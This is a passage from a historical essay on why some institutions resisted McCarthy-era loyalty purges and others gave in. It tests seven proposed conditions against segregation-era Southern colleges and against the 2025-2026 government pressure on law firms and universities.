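The trustees considered the director's re-election on October 1, 1954, and Oppenheimer stayed. He was still in charge three years later, when Byron (1957) described the place in *The Institute*, an article for Harvard's student newspaper. He may have been penalized slightly, since by-laws adopted in December 1954 no longer made the director a member of the board of trustees, though they gave him a seat on all its committees. Stern's notes give no reason for the change.

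Several things made it easier for the Institute to keep its director. He did not need clearance to choose scholars or run seminars, whereas Condon could not do Corning's Navy work without it. The Institute had its own money, an endowment of about $18 million by 1957. It also had a written principle, because its founders had told the trustees in 1930 that they could accept no conditions on personnel except those that served the Institute's purpose. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Report of the Director, 1948-1953* (1954) reprinted their letter in the year of the hearing. The founders were writing mainly about race, religion and sex, but the wording covers politics too.

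The faculty had also acted early, issuing a joint statement of support when the news broke in April. Some of the professors were not Oppenheimer's friends. His secretary, Verna Hobson, named Veblen among the three who gave him the most trouble, and she remembered Veblen refusing to leave a meeting, probably in 1955, until Oppenheimer moved everyone else to another room. Veblen seems to have defended Oppenheimer because he cared about academic freedom. The Institute kept its commitment but sacrificed little by doing so, since dismissing Oppenheimer would probably have caused it more harm than keeping him.

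Strauss may have been less of a threat to Oppenheimer than his position on the board suggests, since Stern attributes the plan for a meeting to Maass. Gates did more damage to Condon at Pennsylvania than Strauss did to Oppenheimer, perhaps because it is easier to block an appointment than to remove someone. A trustee can object to a newcomer in private, but removing Oppenheimer would have required a meeting, and the faculty were already on record against his removal.

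Other institutions only had to decide whether to invite Oppenheimer. In 1955 Henry Schmitz, the president of the University of Washington, vetoed his physics department's request to have Oppenheimer lecture there, and some scholars boycotted the university in response. The Harvard Crimson reported that the faculty senate voted 56 to 40 to condemn the veto, but also asked the scholars to end their boycott and affirmed its faith in Schmitz. Harvard appointed Oppenheimer its William James lecturer for the following year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Two Professors Praise College For Oppenheimer Appointment* (1955).

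### Scientists from abroad

The government had more power over the Institute's visitors. Paul Dirac, a British Nobel laureate who had visited the United States several times in recent years, accepted an invitation to spend a year at the Institute. In May 1954 he said that officials had "turned down flat" his visa application under a section of immigration law that covered everyone from vagrants to stowaways. Three Princeton physicists called the policy "organized cultural suicide" in the *New York Times*, and within weeks the State Department ordered a review. According to the *Times*, the "atmosphere" in the country had contributed to the refusal, and officials might have approved the same application a few years earlier.

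The trouble for Bernard Peters, a German-born physicist at the University of Rochester, began in 1949, when Oppenheimer told a closed session of HUAC about Peters's Communist past and a Rochester newspaper printed a summary. Condon, Peters and the physicist Hans Bethe were among those who protested, and Oppenheimer then wrote to the newspaper to defend Peters's right to his job. When the AEC ruled against Oppenheimer in 1954, the majority cited this letter as a defect of character because it contradicted his testimony. Smyth thought it showed only that Oppenheimer did not want political views to disqualify a scientist from teaching. Peters left for a research institute in India in 1951 and later moved to Denmark, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

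### Grants for research with no secrets

Officials and members of Congress wanted to test the loyalty of scientists who published their results openly, as well as those who did secret work. In 1950 the House passed a bill to create the National Science Foundation, an agency that would pay for basic research. The bill's loyalty clause covered people who had ever belonged to an organization on the attorney general's list. The Harvard Crimson's *Unscientific Method* pointed out that this was stricter than the rule for Atomic Energy Commission fellowships, which often involved classified material.

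In April 1954, thousands of biomedical scientists heard at an annual meeting that the Public Health Service, which funded medical research, had rejected some respected researchers' applications without explanation and revoked other researchers' grants. The biochemist John Edsall, who was there, recalled in *Kicking Joe McCarthy Out of the Lab* that these researchers could learn only that the decisions rested on unknown informers' reports in their security files, and could not reply to the charges. They lost their reputations as well as their funding, and assistants paid from the same grants suffered too.

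The Harvard Crimson reported that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which oversaw the service, defended its policy of denying support to anyone who had engaged in subversive activities or whose loyalty was in serious question. The government can reasonably argue that nobody has a right to a grant. But by Smyth's definition these researchers could not be security risks, because they had no secrets to reveal, and even Oppenheimer had received written charges and a hearing. Edsall cited the case of John P. Peters, who lost his position as a special consultant to the service because of accusers who would not speak under oath, although prominent people had openly defended him.

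A grant was also easier to withdraw quietly than a tenured post, since the service could turn down an application and say nothing.

Scientists eventually got a say in the policy. Early in 1955 the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences how the government should handle questions of loyalty when it funded unclassified research, according to Physics Today's *NAS to Study Loyalty Problem* (1955). The academy's president, Detlev Bronk, appointed a committee of seven under Julius Stratton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One member, the physicist Robert Bacher, had testified for Oppenheimer. Physics Today published *Stratton Committee Reports* in May 1956, two years after the researchers at Edsall's meeting learned that their grants were gone.

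## What best explains why some institutions held and others folded?

Comparing two institutions, such as General Foods and ABC in 1950, can suggest why one held and the other folded, but any two institutions differ in many ways. The best evidence from many institutions comes from colleges. In the spring of 1955, interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 American colleges and universities about how the purges had affected academic freedom. The Fund for the Republic, which also paid for Cogley's study of blacklisting, sponsored the survey. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens published the results in 1958 as *The Academic Mind*.

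### Attacks, caution and college quality

Lazarsfeld and Thielens tabulated 990 incidents that had threatened a teacher's career for reasons other than academic incompetence. Politics figured in 54 percent of the incidents and probably in another 7 percent (Swanson 1959, *A New Study Shows What Happened To Social Scientists*). The college dismissed the teacher in 18 percent, and the teacher resigned under pressure in another 4 percent. The outcome was unclear in 35 percent, so the true share of lost jobs was probably higher. Government committees had started only about a fifth of the incidents with a known source. The other accusers included community groups, newspapers, alumni, students and colleagues, so many colleges faced accusers far less powerful than HUAC.

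Lazarsfeld and Thielens also ranked the colleges in four groups, using measures such as library size, spending per student and the share of teachers with doctorates. The higher-ranked colleges drew more attacks, and their professors reported heavier pressure on the administration. Professors there also tended to worry more, but worry did not always make them careful. According to Swanson, 23 percent of professors at the lowest-ranked colleges had taken precautions, such as toning down their writing or avoiding political topics with colleagues, compared with 22 and 27 percent in the two middle groups and 19 percent at the highest-ranked colleges.

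These differences are modest. If each group had about 600 people, chance would rarely produce the eight-point gap between the top two groups, but it could produce the four-point gap between the top and the bottom. Professors at the same college also influence one another, which makes the comparison even less certain.

The most heavily attacked colleges had the least cautious professors, and Samuel Stouffer, a Harvard sociologist who advised on the survey, thought this was because their administrators were more willing to protect academic freedom. Swanson agreed, writing that the top group consisted mostly of larger and wealthier private institutions whose trustees and administrators were protective of the faculty. The next group contained prominent public universities and large private colleges that relied on public support. They were well known enough to attract accusers, but they needed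 the public's money too much to resist.

This is probably the most quoted finding about which institutions held firm, but nobody measured it. Tiede (2022), in *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind*, points out that *The Academic Mind* has no scale of how well each administration defended its faculty. Its chart of "administrative shortcomings" shows what they would have to look like to explain the book's other results. Lazarsfeld wrote in 1975 that the survey should probably have asked how much administrations protected their teachers from outside attack.

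The survey also relied on professors' accounts of their own behavior. A reviewer in The Harvard Crimson argued that fear mostly works by influencing which questions people ask. A professor who quietly stopped lecturing on Russia could sincerely tell an interviewer that he never avoided controversy.

### Who wanted the repression?

Public opinion cannot easily explain why similar institutions behaved differently, because it was so one-sided. According to Good Authority's *Is Joe McCarthy Still with Us*, 68 percent of people in Stouffer's 1954 national survey would not have let a Communist give a speech. Tiede reports that only 6 percent thought a college should keep a professor who admitted to being a Communist, compared with 35 percent of the social scientists in the 1955 survey. Stouffer also found that people who saw a greater danger to the country were much less tolerant.

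Gibson (1988), in *Political Intolerance and Political Repression During the McCarthy Red Scare*, concluded that elites were generally responsible for the repression and the public was not. He compared the repressive laws that each state passed with Stouffer's interviews on tolerance, which covered both ordinary people and local leaders, such as school board presidents, American Legion commanders and union officials. In his statistical model, states with more tolerant leaders had less repressive laws (a standardized coefficient of −0.35), while the tolerance of ordinary residents made almost no difference (−0.06).

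Gibson's conclusion goes further than the data support. The statistician David Freedman notes in *Linear Statistical Models for Causation* that Gibson had data on the public for 36 states and on leaders for only 26. With so few states, the difference between the two coefficients is not statistically significant, so the public and leaders may have mattered equally. Gibson also used opinions from 1954 to explain laws from 1945 to 1965, so some of the laws came before the opinions. *Red Scare Politics*, a study of California, found pressure from both above and below.

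Schrecker and the sociologist Lionel Lewis both blamed the people in charge of universities. Lewis reviewed campus cases in *Cold War on Campus* (1988) and wrote that academic authorities, above all presidents, "brought the Cold War to campus". Lenski (1989), in *Resistance to McCarthyism at the University of Illinois*, offers a counterexample in President George Stoddard, who doubted that a Communist was fit to teach but resisted outside pressure on the university. Lenski's study is an undergraduate thesis written at Illinois, so it may be biased in its subject's favor. Lewis's claim is too broad even without it, because presidents at Washington and Rutgers helped to remove professors, while Harold Taylor at Sarah Lawrence and Nathan Pusey at Harvard defended some of theirs.

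### Seven conditions

If the president's character were the whole explanation, it would be impossible to predict what an institution would do until someone tested it. The cases suggest seven conditions that an outsider could check in advance, or at least early on:

- whether the institution depended on one payer;
- whether it had a specific rule before the case arose;
- who had the final vote;
- whether a leader refused publicly and early;
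- whether its peers refused together;
- whether it accepted the accuser's premise, meaning the view that party membership, or silence about it, made someone unfit;
- whether the law protected the accused at the time.

In *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), the management scholar Christine Oliver described five ways an organization can respond to outside pressure. It can acquiesce, compromise, avoid the demand (for example, by appearing to comply), defy it, or try to change the people making it. She predicted more resistance when the organization depends little on whoever is pressing it, when others it depends on want something different, when the demand conflicts with its goals, when few similar organizations have complied, and when no law compels it to comply. Her theory covers organizations in general, so the purges are a fair test of it.

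| Institution | One payer? | Specific prior rule? | Final vote | Early public refusal? | Peers refused together? | Accepted the premise? | Legal protection? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | Yes | Yes | Regents | No | No | Yes | No | Folded |
| University of California | Yes | Partly | Regents | No | No | Yes | Yes, enforced late | Folded |
| Rutgers | Partly | No | Trustees | No | No | Yes | No | Folded |
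| New York University | No | Partly | Governing council | No | No | Yes | No | Folded |
| Harvard | No | Yes | Governing board | Partly | No | Partly | No | Held for some |
| Sarah Lawrence | No | Yes | Trustees | Yes | No | No | No | Held, with one unexplained resignation |
| Institute for Advanced Study | No | Yes | Trustees | Yes, by the faculty | No | No | No | Held |
| Film studios (Hollywood Ten) | No | No | Executives | Yes | No, they punished together | Yes | No | Folded |
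| NBC (Jean Muir) | Yes | No | Sponsor | No | No | Partly | No | Dropped her |
| ABC (Gypsy Rose Lee) | Unclear | No | Network president | Yes | No | No | No | Kept her |
| Broadway producers | No | No | Each producer | Yes, by the union | Yes | No | No | Mostly kept hiring |
| CIO | No | No | Convention and board | Yes | No | Yes | No | Folded |
| Longshoremen (ILWU) | No | Partly | Members | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Held |

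Many of these entries are judgment calls, and knowing that an institution held makes a helpful condition easier to notice. NBC and ABC had made no relevant commitment, so their rows record only what happened to the performer.

### Dependence on one payer

The best support for this explanation is that Broadway, with its many backers, kept hiring actors whom television dropped, and a single sponsor often paid for a television program. The universities of Washington and California both depended on state legislatures, and both folded. In Lazarsfeld's study, professors were most cautious at the second-ranked colleges, which were prominent and relied on public support.

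NYU is the best counterexample to the idea that financial independence protected institutions. It was private, and nobody could have closed it by withdrawing money, yet it suspended Edwin Berry Burgum within hours of his testimony. The film studios had millions of customers, but they gave in within a month of the hearings.

Oliver's theory suggests that disagreement among the people an institution depends on matters more than the number of people funding it. NYU's chancellor was raising money from businessmen who probably had similar views about Communists, so having many donors didn't give him much freedom. The University of Illinois depended on the state, but the Democratic governor, Adlai Stevenson, and the Republican legislature were deadlocked, and Lenski found that most of the anti-Communist bills failed. A public university that depends on divided politicians may be safer than a private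 one whose donors all agree.

With this change, dependence is one of the stronger explanations, and it can involve more than money. Edward Condon's employer could have paid him indefinitely, but it couldn't give him a security clearance.

### The rule and the people who applied it

Sarah Lawrence is the model for adopting a specific rule early. Its trustees had a written policy on academic freedom in 1938, thirteen years before the American Legion attacked its teachers. Harvard gives better evidence because it allows a comparison between people at the same institution. Wendell Furry and Leon Kamin had the same accusers and gave McCarthy much the same answers, but Harvard kept Furry, who had tenure, and did not renew the untenured Kamin's appointment.

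But Washington had a specific rule too, and the regents dismissed professors even though most of the faculty's tenure committee thought the rule protected them. Johns Hopkins continued Owen Lattimore's appointment without a rule protecting him. He was a lecturer and did not have tenure because he lacked the formal academic credentials, according to The New York Review of Books, which corrected Schrecker on the point. A rule can also work against the accused, as California's 1940 ban on Communists did.

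A rule seems to predict who within an institution will be safe better than it predicts whether the institution will keep its commitments. Rules worked when the people with the final vote felt bound by them.

Who had the final vote mattered a great deal. Regents or trustees dismissed 35 professors whom faculty committees had advised keeping (two at Washington, two at Rutgers and 31 at California). The publisher's summary of *Resisting McCarthyism* (Blauner 2009) counts 69 professors fired nationwide for political reasons, and The New York Review of Books gives the total as a hundred or so. If those figures are roughly right, a third to a half of the known academic dismissals went against the advice of colleagues who had reviewed the cases.

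Faculty control would not necessarily have saved them all. A committee that only gives advice can more easily be lenient, since someone else will face the governor. If the faculty had made the decision, the pressure would have fallen on them. At NYU, where the council also had the final vote, faculty committees found grounds for dismissing both Lyman Bradley and Burgum. In the CIO, convention delegates gave their leaders the power to expel eleven unions. The trustees at Sarah Lawrence and the Institute for Advanced Study held while keeping the decision themselves.

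Who holds the final vote may be a good predictor when the voters themselves would suffer if the institution folded, not only if it held. The longshoremen voted, and they stood to lose the hiring hall if the employers won. Trustees and regents rarely lost anything personally when a professor left.

### Leaders and peers

A leader's early refusal seems to have decided the outcome in some cases. Robert Kintner of ABC asked Gypsy Rose Lee's accuser for proof, and the matter ended. Taylor defended his teachers in public from the start.

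Other leaders refused early and then gave in, or their institutions did. The film studios turned on the Hollywood Ten a month after Eric Johnston had attacked HUAC on their behalf. Philip Murray first refused to sign the non-Communist affidavit, then signed it and presided over the CIO's expulsions. Kintner could apparently settle Lee's case himself, and Taylor's trustees had reaffirmed their policy, whereas Johnston spoke for companies that could change their minds and Murray's union needed the labor board. A leader's public refusal is therefore weak evidence that an institution will hold unless the people who could overrule the leader have committed themselves too.

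Joint action is harder to judge because institutions rarely tried it in defense of the accused. The best examples are small. Syracuse stations jointly faced down Laurence Johnson, and the actors' union and producers probably saved a play in Wilmington.

Much more often, peers coordinated to punish, as the studios did at the Waldorf and the leading universities did in their joint statement of 1953. Oliver's theory would predict this, since each institution that complies makes compliance look more normal to the next. The unions' joint refusal to sign the affidavit collapsed because any union that signed could raid the members of those that had not.

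Peers seem to reinforce whichever choice the group makes first, so coordination matters. But it cannot explain why a group chose to hold or fold.

### Accepting the accuser's premise

The explanation that best fits the table is whether an institution accepted that party membership or silence made a person unfit. Every institution that folded had accepted this. Sarah Lawrence, the Institute, ABC, Broadway and the longshoremen did not treat the accusation as enough to make someone unfit. Harvard partly accepted it. It would normally have dismissed a current party member but did not treat silence as proof, and it held in some cases.

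The premise had respectable defenders, including the philosopher Sidney Hook, who argued that Communists lacked the independence that teaching and research require. *The Case for Cleaning House* (2017) traces his influence on leading figures in higher education and concludes that his view provided the rationale for firing Communist professors across the country. Hook's argument persuaded people who disliked McCarthy, because it presented the dismissals as a defense of academic freedom.

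California's faculty weakened its defense against the loyalty oath by accepting the oath's premise. In March 1950 it voted 1,154 to 136 against the oath, according to The New York Review of Books, but almost as large a majority voted that Communists were unacceptable as colleagues.

The AAUP had much the same problem. Before the purges reached their height, it had declared that Communist Party membership alone was not grounds for dismissal. Tiede reexamined the 1955 survey data and found that the AAUP members in the sample were evenly split on dismissing an admitted Communist, with 40.0 percent in favor and 40.3 percent against. A more energetic leader than Ralph Himstead would still have had to defend the rule to a divided membership. The survey covered only social scientists, who were probably more liberal than other professors, so the membership as a whole may have leaned toward dismissal.

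There are counterexamples. General Foods never said that Muir was a Communist but dropped her from its NBC program anyway. Stoddard agreed with much of Hook's argument and still resisted. The American Civil Liberties Union barred Communists from its own leadership but continued to defend their rights elsewhere.

A more serious difficulty is that institutions sometimes accepted the premise only as they folded. The Rutgers trustees declared that silence was cause for dismissal in the same resolution that gave Moses Finley and Simon Heimlich their ultimatum, so we can't infer from it what caused the decision. The premise can explain a decision only if the institution accepted it earlier, as the California faculty did five months before the dismissals. Several institutions did, and for them this is probably the most useful warning sign. An institution that has already agreed that the accused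 are unfit can still argue about evidence and procedure, but it has given up its best reason for refusing.

### Legal protection

The law eventually helped some people. The California non-signers won their case in 1952, and the longshoremen could strike without signing the affidavit because refusing was legal.

But California is also the best counterexample. Its constitution already barred the state from requiring any oath except the standard oath of allegiance, according to the Free Speech Movement Archives' *The Loyalty Oath at the University of California*. The government code made it unlawful to remove public officers for failing an additional test. The regents went ahead anyway, and the Society for Academic Freedom and Scholarship notes that they gave non-signers no chance to appeal. Two years is a long time to go without a salary, and most professors had signed by the time of the ruling.

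Legal protection therefore doesn't explain well which institutions kept their commitments. The test is weak, though, because the Supreme Court rarely sided with the accused before 1956, so few institutions had a favorable ruling to rely on. In this period, a right on paper did little without a quick court order, but it is unclear what institutions would have done if judges had been willing to act within weeks.

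### A check from the segregated South

Explanations drawn from the loyalty purges should be tested on other cases, such as the similar purge Southern officials conducted after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954. Joy Ann Williamson-Lott, a historian of education, writes in an article for the AAUP that between 1955 and 1965, elite white private universities were the only type of institution that did not fire professors who supported desegregation. Public universities, both white and Black, fired them, and so did private Black colleges.

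It is surprising that private Black colleges folded, because they took no money from the state and many of their trustees and students shared the beliefs that the accused professors were defending. Allen University in South Carolina came close to holding. In 1957 Governor George Bell Timmerman demanded that it fire three professors, none of whom had been involved with the Communist Party. Allen's president agreed, but its trustees put off the vote. The state board of education, which included the governor, then revoked Allen's certification to train teachers, so its graduates could not teach in the state.

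Several trustees wanted to resist even if it meant closing, and the AAUP, the regional accrediting body and the American Civil Liberties Union encouraged them. Allen held out for about nine months, then fired the professors in May 1958. The state restored the certification in June. Allen had no single government payer, but the state controlled the certification, which Allen could not replace.

The elite white universities depended on different outsiders. Their trustees wanted to turn them into national research universities, which required federal aid and foundation grants. Firing a professor for supporting desegregation would have put that money and the universities' reputations at risk. This fits Oliver's prediction about conflicting demands better than a rule that independent institutions hold. Texas Technological College faced both pressures. Its trustees fired three professors in 1957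 and refused to give reasons, but most of the trustees later favored stronger tenure rules, probably because they wanted to recruit faculty nationally.

Some of the weaker explanations again failed to fit the evidence. At Benedict College, also in South Carolina, President J. A. Bacoats at first publicly defended academic freedom, but he asked three professors to resign after the governor made speeches linking the college to communism. The president of Texas Technological College openly criticized his trustees but could not get the professors a hearing. In Arkansas, the Supreme Court struck down the law under which the university had dismissed four professors in a 1960 ruling, but the university still refused to reappoint them in 1961.

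The trustees of Alabama Polytechnic Institute kept their commitment in words only. They promised to defend any professor's freedom in the classroom but refused to renew Bud Hutchinson's contract because he had criticized segregation in the campus newspaper. According to the paper, the board favored "as much free speech as the financial security of the institution will permit".

Who held the final vote mattered at Fisk, whose trustees split along racial lines over Lee Lorch, but it mattered less at Allen, where an all-Black board still gave in.

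This check is not fully independent. Lorch's case belongs to both purges, and Southern officials routinely called supporters of desegregation Communists. Williamson-Lott also says that the elite universities were not hotbeds of dissent, so some may have had few professors to fire. Still, in both purges, institutions held when the people with the final vote depended on someone who would punish them for folding. Without that pressure, a rule, a brave president or a court ruling was seldom enough. Sarah Lawrence is the strongest exception, because its trustees seem to have held mainly out of conviction.

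### Thirteen cases and many causes

Thirteen institutions can cover at most thirteen of the 128 possible combinations of seven yes-or-no conditions. The conditions also tend to occur together. Harvard, Sarah Lawrence and the Institute for Advanced Study were all private and had a rule, and none depended on a single payer, so no statistical method could determine which of these advantages protected their people.

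The table also leaves out how difficult each case was. Phillips and Butterworth at Washington admitted to being current members of the Communist Party. Chicago's accused professors and most of Sarah Lawrence's denied being Communists, and Harvard decided that its three were not current members. No university in the table kept a professor who openly belonged to the party. Some may have held only because they never faced a harder case, and Washington might look better if Phillips and Butterworth had denied their membership.

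Who the accusers attacked may also have mattered. Morison observed in *Academic Freedom*, a lecture from the mid-1950s, that the American public enjoyed seeing professors squirm but did not like attacks on the clergy, and that McCarthy was "brought up short" when he went after the Army and the Methodists. If that is right, an institution's popularity could have protected it regardless of its rules.

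The count of dismissals is uncertain too. If political incidents in Lazarsfeld's survey ended in dismissal as often as the others, his 165 colleges alone fired about a hundred teachers for political reasons, more than Blauner's total of 69 for the whole country. Schrecker argues in *Protecting the Myth of the Ivory Tower* that the harm went beyond the dismissals, because a near-universal blacklist kept most of the dismissed professors out of academic jobs for almost ten years. The New York Review of Books calls her book a good beginning but notes that she found no official list and conceded that the evidence was sketchy. Quiet non-renewals leave even less of a record, and they were the easiest way for a college to give in while appearing to keep its commitments.

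Institutions' accounts of their own conduct also tend to be flattering. Sigmund Diamond, who lost his Harvard offer in 1954, wrote in The New York Review of Books that university authorities, including two deans, had told him and two others that a job or a recommendation depended on cooperating with investigators. None of the three had faced public charges, so they would not appear in any list of Harvard's cases. This is one reason to describe Harvard's outcome as "held for some".

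Critics can also overlook the commitments that institutions kept. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Academic freedom under fire* says that the leaders of research universities failed to defend Oppenheimer and Lattimore, although the Institute for Advanced Study kept Oppenheimer as its director and Johns Hopkins kept Lattimore on its staff. Both accounts could be true, since an employer can keep someone on without defending him publicly.

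## Did the same conditions predict who resisted among law firms and universities in 2025 and 2026?

The seven conditions came from cases whose outcomes were already known, so they need testing on other cases. Two sets arose in 2025, when the second Trump administration threatened law firms linked to the president's opponents and withheld research money from universities it accused of tolerating antisemitism. As in the 1940s and 1950s, the institutions had to choose between their stated principles and the government's goodwill, and some gave in while others refused. The test isn't blind, because anyone applying the conditions in 2026 already knows roughly how these disputes went.

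### The law firms

Trump issued the first order on February 25, 2025, according to the California Law Review essay *Ethics & Independence in Trump’s War on Big Law*. The orders against four of the firms sought to restrict their access to federal buildings and officials and to suspend their lawyers' security clearances, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. They also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, so a client might have to choose between its lawyers and its contracts. One of the four, Jenner & Block, had employed a prosecutor from Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, according to Axios' *Trump order hitting ex-Mueller prosecutor's firm is unconstitutional* (2025). Supporters of the orders thought big firms had used the legal system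 as a weapon for liberal causes.

Perkins Coie sued on March 11, and Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey followed. Paul Weiss, which was also under an order, settled by promising $40 million in pro bono (free) legal work and an end to its diversity policies, according to *Perkins Coie Fights Trump in Court While Paul Weiss Cuts Deal*. Eight more firms then settled before receiving any order. The legal journalist David Lat, in *Trump Executive Orders Expose—And Exploit—Biglaw Vulnerability*, put the nine firms' pledges at $940 million, including $100 million from Skadden and $125 million from Kirkland & Ellis. Most large firms neither sued nor settled, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Big Law Is Standing Down*.

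The four firms that sued won quickly. A judge struck down the Perkins Coie order on May 2, 2025, less than eight weeks after the firm sued, and the other three won by the end of June. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), every court that had considered one of these orders found "grave constitutional violations".

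The Justice Department appealed, told the appeals court on March 2, 2026, that it was dropping the case, and changed its mind within a day. The first pages of its opening brief brought up the nine settlements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s U-Turn in Big Law Fight Shows White House Fury for Firms*, so the government was using the firms that gave in against those that had not. At the hearing on May 14, its lawyer argued that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a security clearance, even if the reason was race or a refusal to pay a bribe (Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026)). Observers expected a ruling within weeks, but the case apparently remained undecided in early December.

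### Why some firms settled

The firms that settled reasonably feared losing their partners, who are a law firm's main asset and can leave. Rival firms have poached partners more aggressively since the 1980s, when a trade magazine began ranking firms by profits per partner, according to *Why Big Law Firms Aren't Standing Together Against Trump's Assault* (2025). If clients became worried, the most profitable partners could take those clients to a rival long before the court cases ended. Kirkland's $125 million pledge was about 1.4 percent of one year's revenue, so a firm that considered only money had good reason to settle.

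Peter Zeughauser, a consultant to law firms, told Bloomberg Government that the firms that settled had also given in to "their highest-earning partners" and to Trump supporters among their biggest clients. The partners with the most influence over the decision were therefore often those with the most to lose from a fight.

The most common explanation for the firms' choices is the type of work each firm did. Like the other explanations, it rests on lawyers' observations, while most published figures describe what happened to the firms afterwards. An industry observer quoted in Above the Law's *When It Comes To Executive Orders, Did Practice 'Pedigree' Have An Impact* (2025) was not surprised that "firms that do deals for a living do a deal". Daily Journal's *A year after Trump's law firm orders* reports a similar divide between firms that focus on litigation and the rest.

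This fits the pattern from the purges, in which institutions kept their commitments when the people with the final vote depended on someone who would punish them for giving in. Clients hire litigation firms for their willingness to fight, sometimes against the government, so the partners could lose business by settling. Clients who hire a firm for mergers have less reason to care whether it settles. Paul Weiss fits the pattern less well because it made a deal despite doing a lot of litigation. A group of its litigators later left to start their own firm, which was widely seen as a response to the deal.

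A simpler version of the dependence explanation, that firms dealing more with the government are more likely to settle, fits the evidence poorly. Washington firms probably deal with the government more than most, but as of April 2025 none of the firms that had settled was based there, according to Axios' *As Big Law folds to Trump, some D.C. firms are fighting* (2025).

The seven conditions also leave out whether a firm was already under a formal order, which seems to have mattered. Bloomberg Government counts five firms as having been under formal orders, and four of them sued, while eight firms that had only been threatened settled. A firm under an order had already suffered some of the damage and had a specific act to challenge in court, whereas a threatened firm could still avoid the damage by settling.

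### The universities

The fullest account of the university disputes is the AAUP's *Extorted Compliance* (2026). The AAUP is a party to the disputes, having sued over money withheld from Columbia, Harvard and the University of California, but it concedes that charges of campus antisemitism were not always groundless. Education Secretary Linda McMahon made the government's case in March 2025, saying that Jewish students feared for their safety and that taxpayer support was a privilege conditional on obeying antidiscrimination laws.

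| University | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | March to summer 2025 | Lost $400 million in grants and contracts, made concessions within two weeks, later settled |
| Pennsylvania | July 2025 | Barred transgender athletes from future competition and apologized to female swimmers; got back $175 million |
| Brown | Summer 2025 | Agreed to report antisemitism allegations that appeared in students' course evaluations |
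| Harvard | April to September 2025 | Refused, sued, and won a ruling against the freeze on about $2.2 billion |
| UCLA | July to November 2025 | Lost $584 million; faculty members sued and won while the university negotiated |
| Virginia | October 2025 | Accepted the attorney general's guidance against diversity programs; paid nothing |
| Cornell | November 2025 | Paid a $30 million fine and promised another $30 million for farming programs |
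| Northwestern | November 2025 | Met several demands after a long holdout; got back most of $790 million |

Columbia got about a fifth of its revenue from government grants and contracts. On March 21, two weeks after losing the $400 million, it agreed to ban some masks, hire 36 officers with the power to arrest people, and put its Middle Eastern studies department under a senior vice provost. McMahon said this could put Columbia "on the right track" but did not promise the money. Days later the interim president, Katrina Armstrong, assured faculty on a private call that there would be "no change to masking". After a transcript leaked, she resigned. The AAUP calls Columbia's eventual agreement the most onerous of them all.

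The government demanded that Harvard end its diversity programs and submit to federal audits until at least the end of 2028. Harvard refused on April 14, lost more than $2 billion in grants and contracts, and sued a week later. Judge Allison Burroughs ruled in its favor on September 3. She found that officials had considered little, if any, data on antisemitism at Harvard before cutting off the money.

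The AAUP concludes that resistance may have worked only where faculty members acted on their own. At Harvard, faculty members and the AAUP sued three days before the university announced its refusal. In California, the regents formed a group to negotiate with the Justice Department, which wanted a $1 billion fine. Researchers and faculty groups sued instead, and Judge Rita Lin restored the grants and barred the government from seeking payments over its civil rights investigations. In February 2026, the government dropped its appeal of the ruling on payments.

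The AAUP stands to benefit from this conclusion, and a suit that it and another union brought over Columbia failed because the judge found that they lacked standing. But faculty members in the 1950s could only advise the trustees, who made the decision. In 2025 some faculty members could sue without the trustees, so the trustees' vote was less likely to settle the matter.

### Seven refusals in three weeks

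On October 1, 2025, the administration offered nine universities a "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education". It promised federal benefits to universities that accepted a list of policies. The Justice Department would decide whether a university had broken the terms, and any that had would have to return that year's federal money. By October 20, seven of the nine had turned it down, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Dartmouth. The University of Texas and Vanderbilt expressed interest.

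Pennsylvania and Brown were among the seven, although both had settled that summer. Virginia was also one of them, and it signed an agreement with the Justice Department two days after that deadline. The character of their leaders can't explain why the same universities refused one demand and accepted another within a few months.

The compact offered future benefits, whereas the earlier demands came with frozen grants or an investigation already under way. The administration also soon opened the compact to every college, so refusing it took no courage or coordination. The law professor Joseph Fishkin pointed out that university leaders could act collectively by doing nothing. The American Council on Education then published a statement against the compact with the support of 36 other organizations. In 1947, by contrast, any union in the AFL or CIO could gain by breaking ranks and signing.

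### How the conditions did

Joint refusal worked, at least when it carried little risk. Law firms also followed one another in settling, with eight doing so soon after Paul Weiss. Hundreds of firms signed a brief supporting the firms under attack, but almost none of the largest or most profitable did.

Legal protection predicted resistance poorly. Judges rarely helped in time during the purges. In 2025 they acted within weeks, but this changed less than one might expect. Cornell settled about two months after Harvard's court victory, and Northwestern settled nearly three months after. Both may have settled because they saw that the government kept punishing Harvard.

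Having stated a rule in advance also explained little about who resisted, because all these universities professed academic freedom and all the firms belonged to a profession that prizes independence from the government.

Whether an institution accepted its accuser's premise best predicted who resisted during the purges, but it predicted resistance only moderately well in 2025 and 2026. Some Columbia trustees agreed with congressional Republicans that the university senate had obstructed discipline, and Columbia had planned some of its concessions before it lost any money. But Harvard, which had also changed its policies to address antisemitism, refused to let the government supervise it.

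Early refusal by a leader is hard to judge as a predictor, because a public refusal or a lawsuit is itself the outcome to be explained. Harvard and the four law firms had not reversed themselves by mid-2026, while Northwestern gave in after holding out for months.

Control of the final vote mattered most at the University of Virginia, where the governor appoints the board. Under Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Trump ally, board members helped force out the university's president. Voters then elected Abigail Spanberger, who had criticized his removal, and she appointed ten of the board's seventeen members within hours of taking office. It is uncertain whether the agreement will survive.

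Dependence predicted resistance well only when measured by who would punish an institution for giving in. Having its own money probably helped Harvard, whose endowment is about $53 billion, but Columbia made concessions within two weeks despite reporting net assets of almost $20 billion.

### What settling bought

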